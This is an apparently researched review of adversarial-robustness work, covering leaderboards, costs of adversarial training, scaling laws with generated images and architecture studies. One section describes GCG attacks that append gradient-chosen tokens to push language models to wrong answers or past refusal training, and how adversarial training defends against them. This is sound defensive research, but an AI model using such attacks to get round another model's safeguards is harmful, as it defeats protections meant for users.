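As of April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench was 73.7%, from a model with 93.7% clean accuracy. The model is a 94-layer network published by Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024 and trained partly on 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked this network first in June 2026. On the other tracks, Croce and colleagues list top robust accuracies of 85.0% for CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.5, 42.7% for CIFAR-100 at 8/255, and 59.7% for ImageNet at 4/255. According to *VanillaBench*, the newest model on the leaderboard dates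 from 2024, so the record may reflect a lack of recent submissions as much as a limit on what is possible.

### How much clean accuracy adversarial training costs

RobustBench lists a model's clean accuracy but not what the model would have scored without the defence. To supply that baseline, Niklas Bunzel's *VanillaBench* compares 186 adversarially trained models on the four tracks with the best and the median undefended model on the public ranking Papers with Code. It also compares each with an undefended network of the same or a similar architecture, and gives a separate average for exact matches.

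| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best undefended model | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

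The gap to the best undefended model overstates how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the best models also have better architectures and far more training data. On ImageNet the best is CoCa, which its developers trained on very large collections of web images. Bunzel calculated a second set of baselines that was meant to exclude models trained on extra data, but the best scores matched those in the first set on all three image datasets. The second set still includes CoCa's 91.0%, so the filter, which relies on labels from Papers with Code, clearly doesn't work as intended. Compared with the median undefended model, the ImageNet gap shrinks from 17.9 to 9.5 points, while the CIFAR-10 gap at 8/255 barely changes, to 11.4.

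The matched comparison is more informative, but 94 of its 184 matches are approximate. For example, Bunzel found no published undefended accuracy for WideResNet-70-16, a 70-layer network common among the most robust CIFAR-10 models, and used a related 40-layer network half as wide instead. The substitution probably makes the gap look too small. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models also used additional training data, which would have helped an undefended network too. Using only exact matches raises the average CIFAR-10 gap from 7.6 to 7.9 points, so approximate matching doesn't seem to distort that average much.

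The CIFAR-100 average is much less reliable. *VanillaBench* reports that its top CIFAR-100 model has 75.1% clean accuracy, 20.2 points below its matched baseline. That baseline would be 95.3%, the accuracy of the 40-layer stand-in on CIFAR-10, a much easier task, so the paper seems to have used the wrong dataset's baseline. The largest matched gap on the track, 34.5 points, fits the same mistake, since it belongs to a WideResNet-70-16 whose 60.9% clean accuracy is about that far below 95.3%. The 14.0-point figure for exact matches avoids this problem but is based on only ten models. Some of the paper's captions are also wrong. One puts every robust CIFAR-10 model below 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.5%.

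Hou and Liu's experiment provides a check on the leaderboard averages, since they trained the defended and undefended versions of each network themselves. Adversarial training at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11.0 points for the 18-layer network and 9.0 for a wider 28-layer one. On CIFAR-100, the losses were 19.8 and 18.1 points. For a developer without extra data, these figures are better estimates of the loss than the leaderboard averages, which mix many recipes and leave out most failures.

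Across the leaderboard, the more robust models also tend to be more accurate on ordinary images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 93.7% clean accuracy, six points above the average for the whole track. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of newly published robust models rose from 60.3% in 2020 to 77.4% in 2024. Larger networks and more data can raise both clean accuracy and robustness, but within a single recipe, a larger perturbation budget in training or a heavier TRADES penalty still trades clean accuracy for robustness.

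### When the defence is worth having

A rough calculation with the CIFAR-10 averages shows how rare attacks can be before adversarial training stops paying for itself. The defended model has 87.5% clean and 53.4% robust accuracy. A gap of 7.6 points puts the undefended model at 95.1% on ordinary images, and it is reasonable to assume that it fails on every attacked one, since the undefended network on RobustBench scores 0.00% under AutoAttack. If attackers alter a share *p* of the inputs and all errors cost the same, the two models make equally many errors when

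7.6 × (1 − p) = 53.4 × p

This gives *p* = 7.6 / 61.0, or about 12%. If attackers alter a smaller share of inputs than that, the undefended model makes fewer mistakes. The same calculation for ImageNet gives about 15%.

Few services face malicious inputs at such a rate, but errors under attack and ordinary errors rarely do equal harm. A forged input that gets past a face-recognition lock does more harm than asking an honest user to try again. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share on CIFAR-10 falls to 1.4%. A better model also lowers the break-even share. Bartoldson and colleagues' network breaks even at about 7% against the best undefended model, and at about 2% against Bunzel's stand-in for its architecture.

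Whether adversarial training is worthwhile also depends on the strength of the attack. Hou and Liu's undefended network still classified 57.9% of images correctly when the attacker could change each value by only 1/255. Their network trained for 8/255 gives up 11 points of clean accuracy, so against such attackers it is more accurate overall than the undefended one only when more than a third of inputs are malicious. The network trained for 1/255 breaks even at about 6%. Developers who copy the benchmark budget without considering what their attackers can do may therefore lose accuracy for protection they don't need.

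### Adding a step after adversarial training

The leaderboard also includes two methods that modify an adversarially trained model without retraining it. MeanSparse, by Amini and colleagues, changes the network's features, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. It replaces values close to a feature's average with the average itself. Small variations around the average contribute little to correct answers, but an attacker can add many of them together. On CIFAR-10, adding MeanSparse to Bartoldson and colleagues' network raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.7% to 75.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 93.6%. *VanillaBench* therefore treats MeanSparse models as the most robust on all four tracks.

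That gain disappeared under a better attack. When MeanSparse replaces a feature with its average, small changes to the input no longer affect that feature, so the gradient omits a direction that may still help the attacker. An adaptive attacker can compute the gradient using a smooth approximation of this replacement, a technique known as BPDA. RobustBench lists 73.1% robust accuracy for the CIFAR-10 model after such an attack, slightly less than the network had without MeanSparse. The RobustBench table for CIFAR-100 shows the same reversal, as do the figures from Croce and colleagues and *VanillaBench* for the other two tracks.

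| Track | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, under AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 85.0% | 87.3% | 84.3% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 59.6% | 62.1% | 58.9% |

The remaining differences, of about half a point, are too small to conclude that MeanSparse does harm, but there is no good evidence that it helps. Other small gains measured only with AutoAttack may also be unreliable.

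MixedNUTS, by Bai and colleagues, is designed to recover clean accuracy. It runs a robust classifier and an ordinary one on the same image and combines their class probabilities. Robust classifiers tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. MixedNUTS adjusts the scores to amplify this difference, so that the robust classifier determines the prediction when it is confident and the more accurate ordinary one can determine it otherwise. Neither network needs further training, but each prediction requires running both.

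On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS has 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy. A single robust network with the same architecture as its robust half has 93.3% and 70.7%, so mixing raises clean accuracy by about two points and lowers robust accuracy by one. By the calculation above, mixing is worthwhile unless attackers alter more than about two-thirds of the inputs. The gain is much larger on CIFAR-100, where MixedNUTS has 83.1% clean accuracy, compared with 75.2% for the leading single network, and robust accuracy falls by less than a point.

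MixedNUTS's robust accuracy is more trustworthy than the first figure for MeanSparse, because Bai and colleagues designed an attack for their own method. This adaptive version of AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, from 70.1% to 69.7%, according to an older copy of the leaderboard on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website. The smallest gap to the best undefended CIFAR-10 model, 4.27 points, belongs to adaptive smoothing, an earlier method from the same group that also mixes two classifiers but requires training a third network. *VanillaBench* attributes that figure to MixedNUTS, whose gap is 0.04 points larger but whose robust accuracy is 1.7 points higher.

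### Limits of the leaderboards

A model's rank against one kind of attack is weak evidence of its robustness to other kinds. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points when ten models from the CIFAR-10 L∞ leaderboard face attacks in several norms. That figure needs confirmation because the paper lists a reference score of 64.6% for one of the models, while RobustBench lists 60.7%. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on images with heavy artificial fog. The undefended model classified 74% of them correctly, while the three adversarially trained models classified between 22% and 39% correctly. However, adversarial training does help on average across all the corruptions in that collection.

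The leaderboards' entry rules exclude defenses that involve randomness, such as voting over noisy copies of an input and many purifiers. This limits how well the leaderboards can be used to compare the four stages, since the main L∞ and L2 tracks mostly cover training methods. The only post-processing methods on these tracks are ones such as MeanSparse and MixedNUTS, which are deterministic and start from an adversarially trained network.

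The leaderboards also do not show how robustness changes with image size, because the ImageNet track uses half the L∞ budget of the CIFAR tracks. The leading ImageNet model's 59.7% is therefore not comparable with 73.7% on CIFAR-10. Even ImageNet images are far smaller than most medical scans.

It is also hard to tell which change made a model better. The current CIFAR-10 leader's robust accuracy is about 21 points higher than that of the 2019 TRADES entry, but the leader is also a much larger network and was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. A few pairs of entries are easier to compare. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues submitted two networks with the same architecture, one trained with additional data and one without. With the additional data, robust accuracy was 65.9% instead of 57.1%, and clean accuracy was 91.1% instead of 85.3%.

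## Scaling experiments with data, model size and compute

Scaling experiments can separate the effects of data, model size and computation, which often all differ between leaderboard entries. Researchers keep one training method, vary the number of weights and training examples over a wide range, and fit a curve to the results. The curve is usually a power law, in which each tenfold increase in a resource multiplies some measure of error or accuracy by the same factor. Researchers can use it to predict the results of a larger run before paying for one, though the prediction becomes less reliable the further it extends beyond the runs used to fit the curve.

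Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10. They fitted a power law to the accuracy under AutoAttack of the most robust network at each level of training computation. The exponent was 0.01, so ten times the computation would raise a robust accuracy of 60% to only about 61.4%. The result is discouraging, but the networks on the curve also differed in training method, including the loss and the number of search steps. No network was trained on more than a million extra images, so the larger runs may have had too little data.

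### Generated images as training data

Theorems on sample complexity suggest that robust learning needs far more data than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. Since 2021, researchers have made up most of the shortfall with diffusion models, which generate images by removing random noise step by step. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) lists results for one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, tested with AutoAttack at 8/255. None of these networks used outside photographs.

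| Work | Generated images | Images processed in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | None | 10 million | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 1 million | 40 million | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million | 100 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 1 million | 20 million | 92.0% | 65.5% |
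| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million | 100 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Several groups had tried ordinary augmentation in adversarial training without success. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, made it work by also averaging the network's weights over the course of training. They got a larger gain from generated images, which vary more than altered copies of the same photographs. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, found that the extra images need not be good, since random samples from a simple Gaussian distribution fitted to each class improved a smaller network's robustness.

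Better images do help more, however. With a million generated images, Wang and colleagues' network was 1.3 points more robust than Rebuffi and colleagues' and 3.4 points more accurate on clean images, after half as much training. The main change was a newer generator, which had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 1.97, compared with 3.17 for the older one. FID is the usual measure of quality for a collection of generated images, and lower is better. To compute it, researchers pass real and generated images through a standard recognition network called Inception, fit a Gaussian to the features of each collection, and measure the distance between the two Gaussians. An FID of zero means that the features have the same averages and vary together in the same way. Wang and colleagues could not tell the two generators' images apart by eye, but the classifier still benefited from the newer ones.

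Going from one million to 50 million generated images added another 5.2 points of robust accuracy, but the network given 50 million images also trained five times as long. The effects of more images and longer training are hard to separate because they depend on each other. With only the original photographs, long adversarial training eventually lowers robust accuracy on test images, which is called robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues report that the newer generator's images eliminated this problem, so the extra images may have helped partly by making longer training useful.

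### A formula for robust loss

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe their results in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* as the first scaling laws for adversarial training. Debenedetti and colleagues had published their power law four months earlier, but it did not account for data quality. Bartoldson and colleagues kept Wang and colleagues' method, with the TRADES loss and a ten-step search at 8/255, and trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights. Their training sets had 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and each network saw almost all of its images only once.

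They produced seven levels of image quality, mostly by changing how many steps one diffusion model took to remove the noise. With five steps its FID was 35.5, and with 20 it was 1.8. The best of the other generators reached 1.65. To the results they fitted the formula

L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

Here *L* is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training images. A/N^α is the part of the loss that a larger network can remove, and B′/D^β is the part that more data can remove. E′ is irreducible, meaning that it remains however large the network and the training set become. The fitted exponents are α = 0.24 and β = 0.23, and *A* is 6.69. Image quality enters through the other two constants:

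E′ = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

B′ = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28

Poor images raise the irreducible loss and reduce the part that more images can remove. At an FID of 6.8, E′ is 0.67, compared with 0.56 for the best generator and 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect one. The formula also accurately predicted losses for two generator settings that were not used in the fit. But it fitted the worst images poorly, so Bartoldson and colleagues developed a more complicated formula that covers all seven levels.

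Training a network with *N* weights on *D* images takes about 7,822 × *N* × *D* FLOP, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger network and more images. With good images, it is best to increase both at about the same rate, so ten times the compute goes into roughly three times the weights and three times the images. With the worst images, more data helps less, and ten times the compute is better used for about five times the weights and less than twice the images.

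By this standard, Wang and colleagues' network of 267 million weights was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount to train a network of 79 million weights on more images. The smaller network reached 71.6% robust accuracy, against 70.7% for the larger one, and needs less than a third of the computation for each prediction. Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network has 366 million weights and the highest robust accuracy on the leaderboard, 73.7%. Training it took more than 10^21 FLOP and used CIFAR-10's photographs and 300 million distinct synthetic images, some of them more than once.

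### The predicted plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. To convert losses into accuracies, they fitted a straight line to their results:

robust accuracy ≈ 1.26 − 0.75 × L

An irreducible loss of 0.48 gives a plateau of about 90%, assuming perfect synthetic images. With the best generator available, the same calculation gives about 84%.

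The formula gives a loss of about 0.70 for the record network, so the predicted plateau depends on both the formula and the straight line holding far outside the range of any actual run. The more complicated formula gives an irreducible loss of 0.52, which would lower the plateau to about 87%. A plateau somewhere below 100% seems likely, but its height is uncertain by at least a few points.

They also estimate that matching people would take about 10^30 FLOP even with unlimited perfect data, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the record network. The estimate is so close to a plateau that it is extremely sensitive to the plateau's height, so it is best read as a sign that scaling alone is hopeless. The simpler formula gives about 89% at 10^30 FLOP, slightly below their estimate of 90.5% for people,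 while under the more complicated one no amount of computation would be enough.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

The figure for people comes from a small study. AutoAttack had fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and Bartoldson and colleagues showed these altered images to three members of their research group and to GPT-4, a language model that accepts pictures. Each named the class and gave a confidence level. The people averaged about 64% correct. Their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5% if they also recognised every image that the network got right, which is a generous assumption.

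This is the source of the claim that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their labels, which somewhat overstates the problem. The same people misclassified more than a tenth of the 2,629 images before the attack, so perhaps a third of their errors come from photographs that were already hard to recognise. Bartoldson and colleagues also used a stricter test, which counts an image as valid if at least two of the four participants, or one confident person, named the right class. By that test, 727 images, or 7% of the test set, were invalid. The network and most of the people classified about two-fifths of these as the same wrong animal or object. The others showed nothing clearly recognisable.

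Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. Invalid images therefore explain just over a quarter of the network's errors, and most of the gap between the network and people remains. The gap would probably be smaller if the attack had targeted human vision, since AutoAttack chose these changes to fool this particular network.

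Yang and colleagues' measurements give a reason to doubt Bartoldson and colleagues' conclusion that perfect robustness is impossible on this benchmark. On CIFAR-10, the closest images from different classes are almost seven attack budgets apart. A picture of a horse altered within the budget is therefore nearer to the original than to any known picture of a dog, even if people now see a dog. A classifier could in principle recover the original label and score above 90%, but some of its labels would have to differ from what people see. There seems little reason to want that, so the last few points of robust accuracy at 8/255 are a poor target. The same problem may affect training, because Bartoldson and colleagues found that the weaker ten-step search can also produce images that people misread.

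### Language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran a comparable experiment on text. They used ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tasks were classification, such as detecting spam or deciding whether an IMDB film review is positive. The main attack, GCG, appends ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the text and uses the model's gradients to choose replacements for those tokens that push the model towards the wrong answer. They calculated the attack success rate using only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

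Size alone was an unreliable defence. On the film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on a task of picking the longer of two words. The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed, except on a test of refusing harmful requests, where larger models did consistently better. Those models had already had safety training, which may explain the difference. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) likewise found that the benefit of size in Qwen2.5 models varied with the type of attack.

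Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, then trained it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. The defence also needed little computation compared with pretraining, the long initial training on general text. For Pythia on the spam task, adversarial training with 0.001% of the pretraining computation cut the success rate of one attack from 50% to under 10%.

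Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved on text, whereas it fell on images. This is probably because the text attack only adds tokens to the original, so the model can learn to ignore them without losing useful information, while an image attack changes the pixels the model relies on. The test sets had only 500 texts, so a drop of about one percentage point could have gone unnoticed.

The protection depended heavily on where the attacker put the extra tokens. When Howe and colleagues inserted them shortly before the end of the text, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while the smaller ones often improved slowly or not at all. No model reliably withstood tokens placed at the beginning. Larger models therefore coped better with a small change in the attack, but size and adversarial training together did not protect against attacks that differed more from those used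 in training.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach the same robustness, but each round took more computation, and the total was higher. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the Pythia data and estimated that the computation needed to push attack success below 10% grows as the number of weights to the power 0.60, so a model ten times larger would need about four times as much. Pretraining computation grows tenfold for the same increase in size, because every Pythia model saw the same amount of text, so adversarial training becomes a smaller share of the total. The estimate is fairly rough because the 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78 and the training schedule varied with model size.

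Howe and colleagues also compared the defender's computation with the attacker's. They measured how much computation an attacker needs on one text to succeed 2% of the time, and how this amount rises with more adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, the slope was below one for every model. With a slope of one half, for example, doubling the defender's computation multiplies the attacker's by only about 1.4. Attackers can therefore keep pace at any fixed model size, although the defender trains the model once and the attacker must repeat the computation for every text.

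The curves moved in the defender's favour as the models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models might take more compute to attack than to defend, if the trend continues. This is a weak basis for planning because a more efficient attack, or a way to find training examples with less compute, would shift all the curves at once.

### Where to spend the next unit of computation

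Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that doubling the number of training images would add about 0.8 points of robust accuracy to their record network, and doubling the number of weights about 0.7. Either change doubles the training computation. Ten times the computation, divided evenly between the two, would add about 2.4 points. The choice between data and size hardly matters for robustness at this stage, so it should depend on how much computation predictions need. A network half the optimal size takes only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss, and a busy service would soon save that much on predictions.

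Improving the generated images looks much more promising than adding computation. In the formula, replacing the best generator's images with perfect ones adds about 4.3 points without any extra training, as much as a hundredfold increase in computation. A real generator would achieve less, and a lower FID doesn't guarantee any gain, since a generator that copied the real photographs would have an FID close to zero but add nothing new. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model in another way, by also training the classifier to match the model's internal features, and reports consistent improvements over adversarial training alone.

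For a language model with no defence, extra computation should go first to adversarial training, which improved robustness far more than a larger model did in Howe and colleagues' tests and used a tiny fraction of the pretraining computation. The training should cover several kinds of attack, because protection carried over poorly to attacks that placed tokens at the beginning of a text. Developers can also spend more computation on each prediction, for example by letting the model reason for longer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that this can make models more robust, but mainly when training has already taught them to apply their security instructions to unfamiliar attacks. Longer reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for training, and it adds computation to every query.

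## Controlled experiments on architecture

A network's architecture is the way its weights are arranged, and it can differ greatly between networks of the same size. To measure how architecture affects robustness, experiments must hold the data, training method and size fixed, which early comparisons often did not do. In 2021, for example, two groups reported that transformers were more robust image classifiers than convolutional networks. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, so its first layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention, which lets every patch draw on every other from the first layer. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that these studies typically compared a convolutional network of 25 million weights with a transformer of 86 million, and that training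 data, training length and augmentation often differed too.

### Attention and convolution

Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 25 million weights, with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million. After ordinary training, both had a clean accuracy of about 77% on ImageNet. After adversarial training at 4/255, ResNet-50 had 26.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and DeiT-S had 35.5%. Replacing ResNet-50's activation function with GELU, which the transformer uses, raised its robust accuracy to 35.5% as well.

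Bai and colleagues could not use one training recipe for both ResNet-50 and the transformer, DeiT-S. Adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed with the transformer's optimiser. With ResNet-50's recipe, DeiT-S's accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack fell by 8.4 points to 31.9%, about level with the original ResNet-50. Training both networks the same way can therefore favour whichever one suits the recipe. Bai and colleagues let each network keep an optimiser that worked for it, which makes the comparison more useful to a developer but does not fully separate the effects of architecture and training.

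The effect of data preparation can also be mistaken for an effect of architecture. When an attacker covered up to a tenth of each image with textured patches, the transformer DeiT-S classified 47.7% correctly and ResNet-50 19.7%, both without adversarial training. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one photograph into another, raised its accuracy to 49.1%. DeiT-S was still clearly more accurate on naturally difficult and corrupted photographs, and Bai and colleagues attribute most of that advantage to attention.

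*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compares two more closely matched networks, ViT-S and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S. They are similar in size, and both cut the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and pass them through a stack of identical blocks. The blocks use attention in ViT-S and convolution in Isotropic ConvNeXt-S. With a basic recipe of adversarial training from random weights, the networks reached 31.8% and 31.7% robust accuracy. With a much better recipe, they reached 44.0% and 44.2%. Attention led by about two points only when the first layers of both networks were also changed. The overall layout mattered more than the choice between attention and convolution. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that starts from smaller patches and shrinks the image gradually, reached 37.1% with the basic recipe.

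### Activation functions and normalisation

ReLU, the usual activation function in convolutional networks, leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so its slope jumps at zero. GELU and SiLU have a similar shape without the jump. The jump matters in adversarial training, which relies on gradients, because it makes the gradient at one point a poor guide to the loss a small step away.

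How much replacing ReLU helps depends on the training. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) also replaced ReLU in ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and gained 2.5 points with GELU and 3.5 with SiLU under a ten-step attack. Bai and colleagues gained nine points under AutoAttack, but they had trained with a single-step attack. With standard adversarial training, Peng and colleagues' unmodified ResNet-50 reached 35.0%, almost the same as Bai and colleagues' GELU version. Much of the nine-point gain may therefore have come from compensating for the weak attack used in training.

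Normalisation rescales a layer's values to a standard average and spread, and usually then applies learned scaling factors. It can determine whether a smooth activation function helps. Peng and colleagues cite work by Shihua Huang and colleagues in which smooth functions beat ReLU only if weight decay, a steady shrinking of the weights during training, was not applied to those scaling factors. A comparison of activation functions is hard to interpret if it omits this detail of the training code.

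### The first layers

The stem is the part of a network that first reduces the image to a smaller grid. A patch stem cuts the image into separate squares, while a convolutional stem uses overlapping filters and usually shrinks the image in several steps. Peng and colleagues tested the effect of overlap alone by moving a 4-by-4-pixel filter across the image in smaller steps. Robust accuracy rose from 31.7% with no overlap to 33.2% when the filter moved one pixel at a time.

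Singh and colleagues replaced the patch stem in three networks, trained them against L∞ changes only, and then attacked them in three norms.

| Network | L∞ 4/255, patch → convolutional | L2 2, patch → convolutional | L1 75, patch → convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% → 37.6% | 28.9% → 40.2% | 8.8% → 18.6% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% → 33.5% | 20.8% → 40.0% | 4.0% → 23.8% |
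| ViT-S | 31.8% → 34.4% | 35.5% → 39.2% | 15.1% → 20.4% |

The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. The gain was small against the attack used in training but often large against the other two, so a leaderboard for a single norm would not show most of the benefit. Singh and colleagues' new stem also contains normalisation and GELU layers, so the overlap may not explain all of the gain.

### Depth and width

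Each layer of a network can amplify a change to its input. Extra depth and width raise the theoretical limit on that amplification, but a network that is too small cannot learn to classify attacked images. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the best balance on CIFAR-10. They started with a WideResNet that has three stages of five blocks of layers each. They tried one, three, five, seven or nine blocks in each stage and trained all 125 combinations adversarially.

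Networks of about 20 million weights differed by about six points in robust accuracy, and some were more robust than networks with over 80 million. The standard design ranked 45th. The five best designs all had one or three blocks in the last stage, and the best had half the weights of the standard design. Removing the last stage lowered robust accuracy by two points. These results are compatible with Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, which sets only a minimum size.

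The six-point spread exaggerates what a developer can gain, because Huang and colleagues ranked the networks on the test images and used only a 20-step PGD attack. The best of 125 results on one test set is partly luck. They then used AutoAttack to compare a reshaped network with a standard one of nearly the same size, about 67 million weights. The reshaped network scored 0.9 points higher with standard adversarial training and 1.6 points higher with TRADES. Stopping the standard network's training at its best point instead of at the end added 3.1 points.

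Peng and colleagues extended the search to networks with three to six stages on ImageNet. They divided each stage's width, in channels, by its depth, in blocks, and averaged the ratios over all stages but the last. The best networks had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, compared with 32 for ResNet-50, so they were deeper and narrower. Changing ResNet-50's proportions to match raised its accuracy under a ten-step attack by 3.3 points, with almost no change in size.

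### Combining the changes

Peng and colleagues then combined these proportions with a convolutional stem, the SiLU activation function, and squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which are small additions that let a network adjust the strength of each channel to the image. The original and modified ResNet-50 both have about 26 million weights. On ImageNet, the modified network had 44.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, against 35.0% for the original. Clean accuracy also rose, from 63.9% to 70.2%, whereas a larger training budget improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

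The gains on CIFAR-10 were much smaller. For a WideResNet with 267 million weights, the changes raised robust accuracy by 1.9 points without extra data and by 1.3 points with a million generated images. With 50 million images, it rose from 70.69% to 71.07%. In repeated runs on ImageNet, the results for a single design had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3 points, so the 0.4-point gain is hard to distinguish from chance.

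Architecture still mattered for the smaller networks when the training data was good. With 37 million weights, the gain from architecture was 3.5 points both without extra data and with a million generated images. The gain was only 0.3 points when the same network was trained with TRADES and no extra data, so a gain measured with one training method is a poor predictor of the gain with another.

### Sparsity and compression

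Developers often want networks that they can shrink after training. One way is to train a network so that a few units have most of the total weight in each layer, and then remove the rest. Another is to build each layer from two thin matrices, which limits the number of independent directions in which it can respond. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues argue in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) that both methods make a network easier to attack.

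Their argument concerns how a layer distributes its strength. Let *S* be the square root of the sum of its squared weights, *h* its number of units, and *k* the number of directions that dominate its response. If the *k* directions are equally strong and the others negligible, the bound that Barsbey and colleagues prove reduces to

largest amplification ≤ *S* × √*h* / *k*

In a layer with 400 units and *S* = 20, no change to the input grows if all 400 directions are equally strong. If one direction has all the strength, a change along it grows twentyfold, and an attacker can find that direction from the gradient.

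The experiments matter more than the upper bound, which cannot show that the harm occurs. Barsbey and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, held *S* fixed, and increased the pressure to concentrate. Accuracy under attack fell sharply, and the attacker's changes lined up with the dominant directions. They found the same decline in larger convolutional networks and in transformers. Adversarial training raised robustness overall, but the relative harm remained.

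The compressible networks withstood pruning better. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the ordinary version was more robust before pruning but lost accuracy much faster as Barsbey and colleagues removed more filters. The compressible version never matched the ordinary one's unpruned performance. Huang and colleagues' finding that a smaller last stage helps is consistent with this, because they removed units before training and did not push the network to concentrate its strength in a few of those that remained. A developer who needs a small network may do better to start with a small one than to train a large one for heavy pruning, though neither study compares the two directly.

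### A ranking that depends on the attack

*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, July 2026) compares three models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. OpenVLA-OFT goes directly from image to movement. DeepThinkVLA first writes out a plan, and RD-VLA refines an internal representation by passing it through the same layers 12 times. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed.

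| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | DeepThinkVLA | RD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 96.5% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| Heavy random noise | 89.0% | 92.7% | 14.8% |
| One-step attack, 8/255 | 83.5% | 55.8% | 65.2% (attack built for DeepThinkVLA) |
| Ten-step attack, 8/255 | 18.2% | 49.8% | 0.0% |

Direct control looks 28 points safer than written planning under the one-step attack but is 32 points worse under the ten-step attack. A one-step attack follows the gradient at the starting image in a straight line, so it can fail when the loss curves away from that line. Trinh and colleagues think this happened with OpenVLA-OFT. They also tried a gradient-free attack, which left the model at 95.5%, but they allowed it only 100 queries and did not run AutoAttack, so the 18.2% could still be too high.

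RD-VLA's 65.2% is misleading for another reason. Trinh and colleagues produced those altered images by attacking DeepThinkVLA, so the figure measures only how well that attack transfers to RD-VLA. An attack on RD-VLA itself left it unable to complete any task. Supporting a claim about architecture therefore requires a strong attack built for each design.

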